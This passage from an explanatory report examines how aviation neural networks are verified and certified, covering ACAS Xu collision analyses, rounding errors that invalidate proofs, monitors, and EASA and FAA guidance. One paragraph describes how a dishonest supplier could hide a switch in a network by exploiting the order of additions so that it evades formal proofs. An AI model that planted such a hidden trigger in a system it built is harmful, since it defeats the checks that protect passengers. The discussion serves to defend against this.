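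Levy and Perl recommend RoMA, a method that makes random changes to an input and records how confident the network is in the most likely wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and uses it to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. On small ACAS Xu networks, its results were within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours. But for very rare failures, the result depends on the shape of the curve beyond the observed scores. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a normal distribution and that the results depend on how the samples are chosen.

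Relying on statistics at the highest levels is impractical mostly because it would take three billion independent, representative landings. Nobody can run that many, and simulating them would require a simulator whose own errors matter less than one time in a billion. Statistical evidence is more realistic for functions with less severe failure conditions. Durand and colleagues assigned their detector to level C, with a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 30,000 failure-free landings.

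Testing can't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion for conventional software either, which is why authorities accept development assurance instead. But development assurance relies partly on a design that people can review, which a camera network lacks. Formal proof can't make up for that lack without a requirement that covers every image. Relying on tests alone is therefore harder to justify for a camera network than for ordinary code.

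Companies can rely less on the network by comparing its output with other sources. Durand and colleagues check the runway's position against satellite navigation and the instrument landing system, a radio guidance system at many airports. If the camera were wrong in one approach in 10,000, the radio guidance were wrong in one in 100,000, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong together only once in a billion approaches. Engineers would need evidence for both error rates and for the independence of the errors.

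## Cases where a proof held and the system still failed

An aircraft can be unsafe even after a verifier has proved that its neural network meets a requirement. The proof may cover a single output when safety depends on a sequence of outputs. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds its results. The verifier is also a program and can contain errors.

### Correct advice that still leads to a collision

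A collision avoidance system issues a new advisory about once a second. Each advisory changes the aircraft's path, which changes the inputs for the next advisory, forming a closed loop. The properties that Katz and colleagues proved about the ACAS Xu prototype concern one run of one network, so they don't describe where the aircraft ends up.

One of those properties is that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching from 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead. The property applies only when both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. The strongest turn the system can command, 3 degrees per second, would move the aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet in that time. The proof is correct, but a turn that starts this late can't prevent a collision.

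Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop. They looked for sequences of advisories that end in a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flies straight. A real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

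Their method works backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collisions into cells according to the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds.
2. For one cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been a second earlier if the last advisory was, say, a weak left turn.
3. Round those earlier positions to a grid, run the networks on each grid point, and keep only the points where they really advise a weak left turn.
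4. Do the same for the other advisories, and repeat from the positions that remain.

If no positions remain, the collisions in that cell can't happen. If the search reaches a position where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it has found a complete path from normal flight to a collision. Because the rounding changes the system slightly, Bak and Tran replayed these paths on the original networks without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and searched again.

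The analysis began with about 1.27 million cells covering the full range of speeds. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the same collision also occurred in the original system. In one case, a slow aircraft starts turning as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but they still collide. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder catching up from behind when the system turns it back.

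A third collision takes 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before the end, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction in the air but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

### Why simulations could miss these collisions

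The prototype's developers had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, the batches averaged 17 collisions each. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were losing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, so roughly 93% of batches would contain no collisions.

The simulations were also misleading about which aircraft were at risk. When the aircraft were losing vertical separation, no collision in 150 million simulations involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second (about 203 knots), but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second (about 571 knots).

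This comparison supports exhaustive analysis over random testing, though it also shows how little the earlier proofs established about safety. But the networks were an early prototype, and Bak and Tran don't report running the original table on the same encounters, so we can't tell whether the networks introduced these faults or learned them from the table. Developers also usually judge a collision avoidance system by how much it reduces total collisions, and a system can do well on that measure while causing a few that would not otherwise have happened.

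### What a closed-loop proof has to assume

Researchers have proved closed-loop safety for similar networks. According to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), they typically combine a network verifier with a method that calculates where the aircraft could go next. Some instead represent the aircraft's motion as a second neural network and verify the two networks together.

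Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, took the more common approach with HCAS and VCAS, the simplified systems that advise turns and climbs. They divided the possible encounters into cells and used a verifier to list every advisory the network might give in each cell. Assuming any of these advisories could occur anywhere in the cell, they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If that set contains no collision, the system is safe however long the encounter lasts.

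HCAS has been proved to keep aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart once they have lost vertical separation. The table compares this proof with the analysis of the ACAS Xu prototype.

| | HCAS | ACAS Xu prototype |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40, with 125 ReLUs each | 45, with 300 ReLUs each |
| Speed of own aircraft | 200 feet per second | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of intruder | 185 feet per second | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
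| Intruder's path | Straight | Straight |
| Direction of search | Forwards from the start of the encounter | Backwards from the collision |
| Result | Proved safe | Collisions found |

The two results are consistent. With speeds fixed at the HCAS values, Bak and Tran proved in about a minute that the ACAS Xu prototype is safe if it rounds its inputs to their grid. With variable speeds, they could prove this rounded version safe only if the aircraft carrying it flew at 1,000 feet per second (about 590 knots) or more, which is faster than airliners normally cruise.

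The HCAS proof also failed when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed even slight variations in the turn rates. They retrained the networks to warn more readily, and could then prove safety if each aircraft's turn rate varied by up to 0.2 degrees per second. An ordinary turn in instrument flight is 3 degrees per second, so the proof still covers only an intruder that flies almost straight. They also couldn't prove HCAS safe if the aircraft's position measurements could be wrong by 5%, or if both aircraft flew at the same speed. The method includes some paths that the aircraft could never fly, so HCAS may still be safe in the cases where the proof failed.

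The VCAS network had a fixable weakness. If the pilot takes up to three seconds to respond, the network can keep reversing its advice. It advises a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb, and by the time the pilot responds, it advises a climb again. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the proof.

A closed-loop proof is much better evidence of safety than a proof about a single network output, but it depends on assumptions about pilots, sensors and aircraft that no network verifier can check. Engineers need flight tests and realistic simulations to measure pilot response times and sensor accuracy. They also need to test encounters outside the assumptions, such as an intruder that turns.

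### Exact arithmetic in the proof and rounding on the aircraft

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and part of a network calculates 100 + x − 100. In exact arithmetic, the answer is x. For x = 0.4, a program that adds first gets 100.4, rounds it to 100, subtracts 100 and returns 0. If it subtracts before adding x, it returns 0.4. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would prove that the program meets a requirement to return at least 0.3 whenever x is at least 0.3, but the program that adds first would violate it.

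Real computers usually use floating-point numbers, which keep about 7 or 16 significant digits, so the errors are much smaller. But a network may add thousands of terms, and different programs and processors add them in different orders. Most verifiers also calculate with floating-point numbers, which can introduce further errors.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether floating-point errors could invalidate proofs in practice. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on two small image classifiers. For each test image, they reduced the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove local robustness. They then searched the range of images covered by the proof for the one closest to being misclassified, and made tiny random changes to it without leaving that range.

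Researchers tested MIPVerify's proofs on 32 images for each of two classifiers, using five standard methods of running the networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified although MIPVerify had proved that no such image existed. A fast method with larger rounding errors failed in half of its 64 cases, and the most accurate method failed in 8.

Jia and Rinard had to adjust the brightness of images to create these failures, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations for unaltered test images. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues changed the network instead, using rounding errors to make its actual robustness differ from what a complete verifier calculates.

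Looser bounds give incomplete verifiers some protection against false proofs. One such verifier, CROWN, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs there. Jia and Rinard could still make it produce one with a specially built network.

A dishonest supplier could use the order of additions to hide a switch in a network. The supplier could include the sum 100 + x − 100, with x fixed at 0.4, and make the network reverse its decisions whenever the sum comes out as 0. In exact arithmetic the sum is always 0.4, so a correct proof about the exact network would not expose the switch. An aircraft computer that adds the terms in an order that rounds the sum to 0 would turn the switch on.

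Most of these failures are deliberate attacks, and they don't show how often rounding would cause an accident. A company that trains its own network can also leave a margin. If it proves that the stopping-distance estimate is never below 412 metres, a rounding error of a millimetre can't bring it below 400. But Jia and Rinard warn that choosing a margin that looks safe guarantees nothing, because the error may be larger than expected. The engineers have to calculate the largest possible error, both in the verifier and on the aircraft.

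### Keeping the network's behaviour the same on the aircraft

Semantics preservation means keeping a network's behaviour the same as it moves from the training software to the aircraft. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this based on the draft of ED-324. The draft calls for a complete written description of the trained network, so that the programmers who implement it don't have to guess what a calculation means.

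The description can have up to four levels of detail. The first gives only the mathematics. The second adds the number format, such as 32-bit floating point, and the third fixes the order of every addition and multiplication. The fourth also specifies the processor's instructions and rounding rules, so that the aircraft produces exactly the same outputs as the training software. Each level reduces the differences between their outputs but takes more work.

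Valot and colleagues let the aircraft's outputs differ from the trained network's, and calculate how large a difference the requirements allow. For example, their helicopter weight estimator had an average error of 0.053 against a limit of 0.07. The average error can't grow by more than the largest difference between the two sets of outputs, so this requirement allows a difference of 0.017. The strictest requirement allows 0.008.

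On 4,288 test samples, the largest difference on an embedded processor was 0.0000007, more than 10,000 times smaller than that limit. Some number formats with fewer digits were also accurate enough, but others differed by 0.02 or more and failed.

The result is reassuring but comes from samples. To transfer a proof to the aircraft, engineers need a limit on the difference for every input in the operational design domain. If they proved that the estimated stopping distance is never below 401 metres and that rounding never changes it by more than 1 metre, the 400-metre requirement would hold on the aircraft. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of such a limit to future work.

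Another option is to quantise the network, which means running it in whole numbers. A sum of whole numbers is the same in any order, as long as it never exceeds the largest number the computer can store. Jia and Rinard recommend this to get proofs that are both sound and complete. But quantisation changes the weights, so engineers have to verify the quantised network itself. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* points out that verifiers designed for floating-point networks don't necessarily work on quantised ones.

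The compiler, which translates the network into processor instructions, must also be trustworthy. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) presents a new compiler for a processor that multiplies 8-bit whole numbers and adds the products in 32 bits, which is enough to add more than 130,000 of them without overflowing. The existing compiler made so many complex transformations that engineers would struggle to trace them. The new one works in small steps and saves the result of each, so a reviewer can follow the network's weights from start to finish. So far, the team has run a small image classifier only in simulators of the processor.

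Tests on the aircraft's computer, which DO-333 requires anyway, can catch many translation errors, but they are much less likely to find rare inputs like those Jia and Rinard had to search for. Engineers therefore also need a calculated limit on rounding errors to cover the inputs they didn't test.

### Errors in the verifier

An error in a verifier can produce a false proof about the whole operational design domain, whereas an error in a test usually affects the evidence for only one case. Jia and Rinard cite reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong results on large sets of problems. MIPVerify sometimes returned "not a number" for networks simplified by removing connections. Most of the tools in the 2026 verification competition gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer.

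Bak and Tran argue that their closed-loop method avoids the rounding problems of network verifiers because it simply runs the networks. This is an advantage, but the aircraft's computer would have to produce the same outputs as the one used for the analysis. Their program also uses linear programming to calculate the aircraft's earlier positions, and they had to avoid numerical problems at the edges of those calculations.

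A company could run two verifiers and compare their answers. This would catch many programming errors, but two tools that both assume exact arithmetic could make the same mistake.

DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, sets out how to qualify a tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for certification. A company has to qualify any tool that replaces, reduces or automates a required activity if nobody checks the tool's output. The five tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The strictest levels are for tools that could put an error into the aircraft's software, such as code generators. A verifier can only fail to detect an error, so it needs TQL-4 or TQL-5.

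For TQL-5, the company mainly has to show that the tool meets the company's needs in the environment where it is used. This is enough if the company claims credit only for the check that the tool performs. If the company also uses the result to justify dropping a different activity, then at software levels A and B the tool must meet TQL-4, which requires more evidence about how it was developed and verified. A company that wants proof to replace structural coverage may therefore have to qualify its verifier to TQL-4.

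A modern network verifier would be difficult to qualify because these tools are large, change often, and may depend on commercial solvers and graphics processors. The alternative is to have the verifier output its proof as a certificate, which a much simpler program then checks.

The version of the lever network with smaller weights gives an example. It computes x + 10r(x − 0.60) − 20r(x − 0.61) + 10r(x − 0.62), and its output must be at most 1.2 for x from 0 to 1. A certificate could contain two cases:

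- If x is at most 0.61, the second and third ReLUs are zero and the first is at most 0.01. The output is therefore at most 0.61 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.71.
- If x is at least 0.61, the first two ReLUs are on and the third is at most x − 0.61. The output is therefore at most x + 0.1, which can't exceed 1.1.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole range, that each inequality follows from the network's weights, and that both limits are below 1.2. Its check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. If the verifier made a mistake, the certificate would fail the check, so the company could qualify the small checker instead of the verifier.

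A proof with millions of cases needs a very large certificate. Checking a certificate doesn't show whether the engineers stated the right requirement, and a certificate based on exact arithmetic doesn't account for rounding on the aircraft. Some verifiers, including Marabou, can produce certificates for certain proofs, but the 2026 competition did not yet require them.

### Monitoring the network in flight

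Engineers can also prepare for the network to be wrong by adding a run-time monitor, a conventional program that checks the network's output during flight and switches to a conventional backup if the output looks dangerous. For the stopping-distance network, the monitor could calculate a rough minimum distance from speed and runway condition. If the network's estimate were shorter than that minimum, the crew would see a cautious figure from a table instead.

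The safety nets for ACAS Xu are a special case, in which engineers identify the network's errors before flight and store the correct advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review concluding that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, run-time monitoring and restrictions on the system's design each meet only some of the certification objectives.

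With a monitor, engineers have to prove that it always switches to the backup in time and that the backup can then keep the aircraft safe, but they may not need to prove that the network is safe. The monitor and backup are conventional programs, so engineers can write complete requirements for them and verify them with ordinary tests, structural coverage or established formal methods. But if the monitor is what prevents a catastrophic failure, it needs the same rigour as any other level A software.

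A monitor can correctly predict a collision and still switch to the backup too late to avoid it. For example, an aircraft flying at 200 feet per second and turning at 3 degrees per second needs about ten seconds to move 500 feet sideways. If it has to move that far to avoid an intruder, but the monitor looks only five seconds ahead, the aircraft will have moved only about 130 feet by the time the intruder arrives. Testing the monitor and the backup separately would not reveal this, so engineers have to analyse them together in the closed loop.

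The monitor also needs reliable inputs. If it uses the same distance sensor as the network, one faulty measurement can make both wrong. For a camera network, a monitor may have no simple way to check the estimated runway position unless the aircraft has another source, such as radio guidance.

Making the monitor more cautious reduces the risk of switching to the backup too late but causes more unnecessary switches. Each unnecessary switch takes the aircraft off a safe course and may confuse the crew. If they happen often, the aircraft will spend much of its time on the backup, and the company will gain little from the network.

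## What the authorities accept so far

An aviation authority decides whether a company's combination of proofs, tests and monitors is enough for certification. EASA has proposed rules for learned components but has not yet adopted them, and the FAA has preferred to decide each application separately. Both are starting with the lower software levels.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, is guidance, not regulation. It lists objectives for a company to meet and, for many of them, an "anticipated" means of compliance, which is a method EASA expects to accept. EASA can apply the paper to a particular project through a document called a Certification Review Item.

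The central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to errors in the data and the training. The company has to show that the network meets its requirements, that it performs well on inputs not used in training (generalisation), and that it still works under disturbances and adverse conditions (robustness).

Engineers often draw the development of a system as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second V for training, which turns the drawing into a W. For the network that estimates stopping distance, the work would go roughly as follows:

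1. Engineers write the network's requirements and define its operational design domain.
2. They collect landings, label each with its actual stopping distance, and divide them into three sets. The training set is for adjusting the weights, the validation set for choosing between candidate networks, and the test set for the final check.
3. They train the network and check it against the test set and the requirements. If it fails and they retrain it, they may need a new test set, because the old one is no longer independent.
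4. They freeze the weights and convert the network into a program for the aircraft's computer.
5. They check that the conversion hasn't harmed the network, then test it on that computer and with the sensors.
6. They confirm that all this verification was complete.

Learning assurance supplements DO-178C, which still applies to the program written in step 4. At level C, engineers would therefore still measure statement coverage of the loop that runs the network, even though a single landing would probably cover every statement in it.

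### Where proof fits in the Concept Paper

EASA's wording on testing and formal methods varies from one objective to the next.

| Objective | What the company should show | Method EASA anticipates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LM-10 | The trained network meets its requirements | Requirements-based testing is "recommended" |
| LM-12 | Small input changes, such as sensor noise, don't upset the trained network anywhere in the domain | Normal cases, edge cases and other special points |
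| LM-13 | The trained network is robust in adverse conditions | Test cases, with formal methods as a "promising" option |
| IMP-06 | Conversion for the aircraft hasn't harmed the network's properties | Specific methods, such as formal methods, are "expected to be necessary" |
| IMP-11 | The installed network meets its requirements | Requirements-based testing is "necessary" |

The wording of LM-10 does not rule out replacing some tests with proof. The objective is requirements-based verification, and testing is only the recommended method. A company could propose to prove that the trained network meets the 400-metre requirement instead of testing it landing by landing.

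IMP-11 leaves much less room for formal verification to replace testing, because the company has to test the network on the aircraft's computer, and again with realistic connections to the sensors and other equipment. Similarly, under DO-333, a company that proves properties of source code still has to test the compiled program.

IMP-06 has the strongest wording in favour of formal methods, but it doesn't clearly require them. It gives them as an example of a suitable method, and the introduction to the same part of the paper also allows engineers to show that both versions of the network produce the same results on the same test data. Those tests could miss rare rounding errors, so EASA's wording gives a company a good reason to calculate a limit on the rounding error as well.

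EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but says they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". That is fair for proofs about camera networks but too pessimistic for networks with a few numerical inputs, because verifiers can now settle questions about the full input range of an ACAS Xu network in under two minutes. In their ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins Aerospace also saw a use for formal methods in checking stability and intended behaviour.

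EASA also suggests using these tools to improve testing. A solver can search for an input that makes the network fail, and engineers can then add that input to the training data and retrain. This is a sensible way to find faults, but any proof about the old weights would not apply to the retrained network.

### What EASA asks for in place of coverage

EASA has a separate step for confirming that verification was complete, which it says supports confidence in the absence of unintended behaviour. Structural coverage analysis serves much the same purpose in DO-178C. Under objective LM-16, engineers check that their verification covers every requirement, every pair of parameters in the operational design domain, and the network's stability across the whole domain. These checks don't include any measure of which units the tests activated, which is reasonable because such measures have performed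 poorly in experiments.

Covering every pair of categories is a weak requirement, because tests can meet it and still miss combinations of three. In the earlier stopping-distance example, 20 tests can cover every pair, but there are 24 combinations of brake temperature, mass and runway condition, so those tests miss at least four. If the network went wrong only for a heavy aircraft with hot brakes on a wet runway, the tests might never try that combination.

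The stability check is more demanding, and a proof could contribute most there. On the lever network, for example, an attempt to prove a limit on how fast the output can change would fail and reveal the spike. EASA doesn't mention formal methods under the stability objective, but its wording doesn't rule them out.

EASA (2026) accepts, in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, that it may be difficult to describe a learned component's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into more detailed ones. DO-333 allows proof to replace structural coverage only if the requirements are complete, so this difficulty would prevent the replacement for many networks. The Concept Paper doesn't offer a solution. EASA relies instead on combining several kinds of evidence, including explanations of the network's behaviour for developers, and on measures to reduce the remaining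 risk.

### Which applications EASA will consider

EASA classifies applications by how much authority the system has, as well as by software level. A Level 1 system assists a person, who makes and carries out the decisions. A Level 2 system can act automatically while a person oversees it and can override it. A Level 3 system has full authority, with a person monitoring from a distance or not involved at all. A network that shows the crew an estimated stopping distance would be Level 1, and one that applies the brakes under their supervision would be Level 2.

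These numbers are independent of the software levels A to E. A Level 1 system can still be critical, because an aircraft could run off the end of the runway if its crew trusts a badly wrong stopping distance.

For now, EASA will accept only applications in which the learned component contains nothing at software level A or B. Its reasons are that there is little experience of using the guidance in operation and that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels aren't available yet. This limit applies to supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. For unsupervised learning, which uses examples without answers, EASA will accept only level D in aircraft.

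A company can't avoid the limit by proving a few properties of a level A network. If it believed that proof was enough for a small network, it would first have to persuade EASA to change its position. Cofer's proposal therefore goes well beyond what EASA currently accepts, since it would allow simple networks at any level if the company can justify the absence of unintended behaviour.

### From guidance to regulation in Europe

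On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposals cover Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data, and a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

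Much remains to be adapted. EASA's terms of reference for this work cover regulations on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and drone traffic, among others, along with all the related certification specifications.

Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the public comment period on the first proposal closed in March. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. Companies therefore can't treat the proposed rules as settled.

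EASA also released a Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, with comments closing on 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge) and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). This doesn't mean that EASA will approve such systems soon.

It is less clear whether EASA has approved any learned component for an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several manufacturers had applied, and that they expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 conference paper reviews the agency's publications and research and mentions no approval. But the paper isn't a list of certified products, so there may have been approvals it doesn't mention.

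### The FAA's roadmap and its criteria for a trained network

The FAA became involved slightly later than EASA and chose to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance as a set of principles rather than detailed rules. The FAA wants companies to use existing certification processes unless these are clearly inadequate, to begin with low-criticality functions, and to help write industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service, and will start with learned AI.

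One of the principles is that the people who design a system, not the AI, bear responsibility. As Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret it, companies will have to show that the AI's decisions can be traced to requirements. Decisions are easier to trace than weights because engineers can compare an output, such as a stopping distance, with the requirement that limits it.

In meetings with industry, the FAA also described six characteristics of a trained network. It expects companies to base requirements on these characteristics and show that the installed system meets those requirements. The table shows how the six characteristics apply to the lever network with the spike, which should output the lever's position but outputs 1.61 at position 0.61.

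| Characteristic | What it means | Lever network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Perfect on 51 evenly spaced positions |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The spike is inside the domain |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of the error in use | 0.01 on average, if all positions are equally likely |
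| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | Depends on the sample: 100 random tests have a 13% chance of finding no error at all |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Up to 101 times the change in the input |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | The 51 positions appear to cover the whole range |

The network looks good by most of these measures. Its average error is only 1% of the lever's travel, even though it breaks a safety requirement. Sensitivity exposes the fault, but only if engineers measure it near the spike or use a verifier to calculate its maximum over the whole range.

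A proof could also establish the largest error anywhere in the domain if the engineers have a trusted reference, as they do for the lever. A proof is much less useful for showing that the data are complete, or for estimating the average error in service, which depends on how often each input occurs.

The FAA also uses "unintended behaviour" differently from the usual sense in software certification. Under DO-178C, the term covers anything that no requirement asked for, including the spike. Under the FAA's description, the spike is a wrong output within the intended behaviour, because the lever is in its normal range. A proof over the operational design domain wouldn't address unintended behaviour in the FAA's sense, so engineers would need another way to handle inputs outside the domain. For four numerical inputs, a simple program could check most of the limits, but recognising an unfamiliar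 camera image is much harder.

### The Recommended Cruise Level network

The best-documented agreement with an authority concerns Recommended Cruise Level, a function from Collins Aerospace that suggests the best altitude to the crew. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function as a low-risk trial. It is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

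The FAA used its "issue paper" process, in which it agrees with a company on how to handle something that existing guidance doesn't cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company began with a document describing:

- the network's design and its operational design domain,
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and how it trained the network, and
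- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's technical standards for equipment. The FAA didn't relax the assurance requirements just because the network was only one part of a larger piece of software.

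This account of the evidence doesn't mention proof. Cofer, the co-author from Collins, has worked on formal verification of several networks and would probably have mentioned proof if it had been important to the agreement. Testing was a natural choice because the slow algorithm can supply the right answer for as many test cases as the engineers want. The algorithm might also have made it possible to prove that the network closely matches it, as the lookup tables did for ACAS Xu.

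The agreement is a precedent for using a neural network in avionics, and it supports the view of Dmitriev and colleagues that the existing guidance can accommodate one at level D. Level D doesn't require structural coverage, so the agreement sets no precedent for replacing coverage with proof.

An issue paper also records an accepted method. It doesn't show that the equipment has passed its final approval or performed well in service.

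### The joint standard that is still a draft

EASA and the FAA usually rely on shared industry standards such as DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a standard for machine learning, called both ED-324 and ARP6983. The committee explained in its statement of concerns why the existing standards were inadequate.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, the first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. For aircraft, a company can't use it for functions that the safety assessment places above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, hasn't agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

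The draft's limit for avionics matches EASA's. For ground systems such as air traffic control, which have their own scales of levels, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's Concept Paper allows for first applications.

The draft groups the network with the programs that prepare its inputs and process its outputs, and calls this unit the "machine learning constituent". Ordinary standards apply to the aircraft systems above this unit and to the software and hardware below it. For the unit itself, engineers follow a W-shaped process much like EASA's, with requirements for both the data and the network's performance.

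This restores some of the traceability lost with a neural network. Engineers can trace the system's needs to requirements for the unit and its data, and the final code to a complete written description of the trained network. They still can't trace individual weights to requirements. For the step from data to weights, the evidence comes from controlling the training and measuring the result. The committee calls this a "performance-based approach", in which safety depends on meeting performance thresholds and keeping errors within accepted limits.

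Such an approach can work at level C for errors that are frequent enough to measure. It gives less protection against a rare, severe fault like the lever's spike, unless a requirement covers sensitivity or the worst possible error. The draft's process allows such requirements, and a verifier could check them if the network is small enough.

The committee has repeatedly needed more time. SAE Update (2024) reports that about 40 members met in Brazil in December 2023 to work on draft 5B, and more than 100 others joined online. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a separate public consultation on draft 7 that August. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

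ED-324 was not finished by the June date. In October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the WG-114 committee still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked examples were due six months later. Even if the committee meets the December date, companies will at first have to apply the standard without those examples. A second issue of the standard is meant to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

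### Judging the process or the finished network

The delay matters more to EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its new rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the installed network.

The lever network supports the FAA's position. Its developers could follow every step of the process and still produce the spike, and an auditor who checked only the process would find nothing wrong. A well-run process therefore can't make up for weak verification of the trained network. The draft also calls for that verification, so the disagreement is about emphasis.

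EASA and the committee also have good reasons to examine the process. There is no formula for checking the helicopter weight estimator's answers, so confidence in its accuracy depends on where the data came from and whether they represent real flights. If the engineers accidentally trained it on some of the test flights, the results could look excellent but be weak evidence of its accuracy on other flights. An auditor would have to examine the records to discover the mistake.

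Formal verification fits the FAA's emphasis on the finished network, because a proof is about particular weights and doesn't depend on how the company obtained them. If a network provably stays within 5% of a trusted physical model over its whole domain, the quality of the training data matters much less. But most of the FAA's six characteristics are statistical, while EASA explicitly names formal methods, so this fit doesn't show that the FAA is more willing than EASA to accept proof.

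The European and US authorities recognise many of each other's certification findings. Without a common standard for learned components, a company selling to both markets might have to prepare two sets of evidence. The same proof could be used in both, but only if the two authorities agreed on the property to be proved, the range of inputs it must cover and the evidence that the verifier is sound.

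The US government has also sponsored research on verification methods. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report published in June 2026, evaluates current methods and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify airborne systems that use AI with confidence.

### What approvals at low levels can show about levels A and B

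Approvals at levels C and D can show whether the new processes are practical. Companies will learn how much work it takes to define an operational design domain and document the data, and authorities will learn how to audit that work. Problems with sensors, changing conditions or crews who trust the system too much may appear in service even if they didn't in testing.

A good service record won't show that a network is safe enough for level A, though. Suppose 500 aircraft carry the same network and each flies 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 1.5 million hours. By the same 3/*n* rule as for test landings, engineers would need the following times to support the rates allowed for each class of failure condition with 95% confidence:

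| Level | Allowed probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 500 aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Less than a day |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 weeks |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 20 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 2,000 years |

Even these figures are valid only if somebody notices every failure. If a cruise-level network suggests a poor altitude, the pilot may ignore it, and nobody will record an error. The result would also apply only to the same network doing the same job in similar conditions, so a thousand good altitude suggestions would be very little evidence about a network that steers around other aircraft.

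Experience at level D is also a poor guide to replacing structural coverage, since structural coverage is not required below level C. Level C projects could apply both proof and requirements-based testing to the same network and record which faults each one finds, a comparison missing from the published case studies. A company could do this without relying on the proof to prevent a catastrophe.
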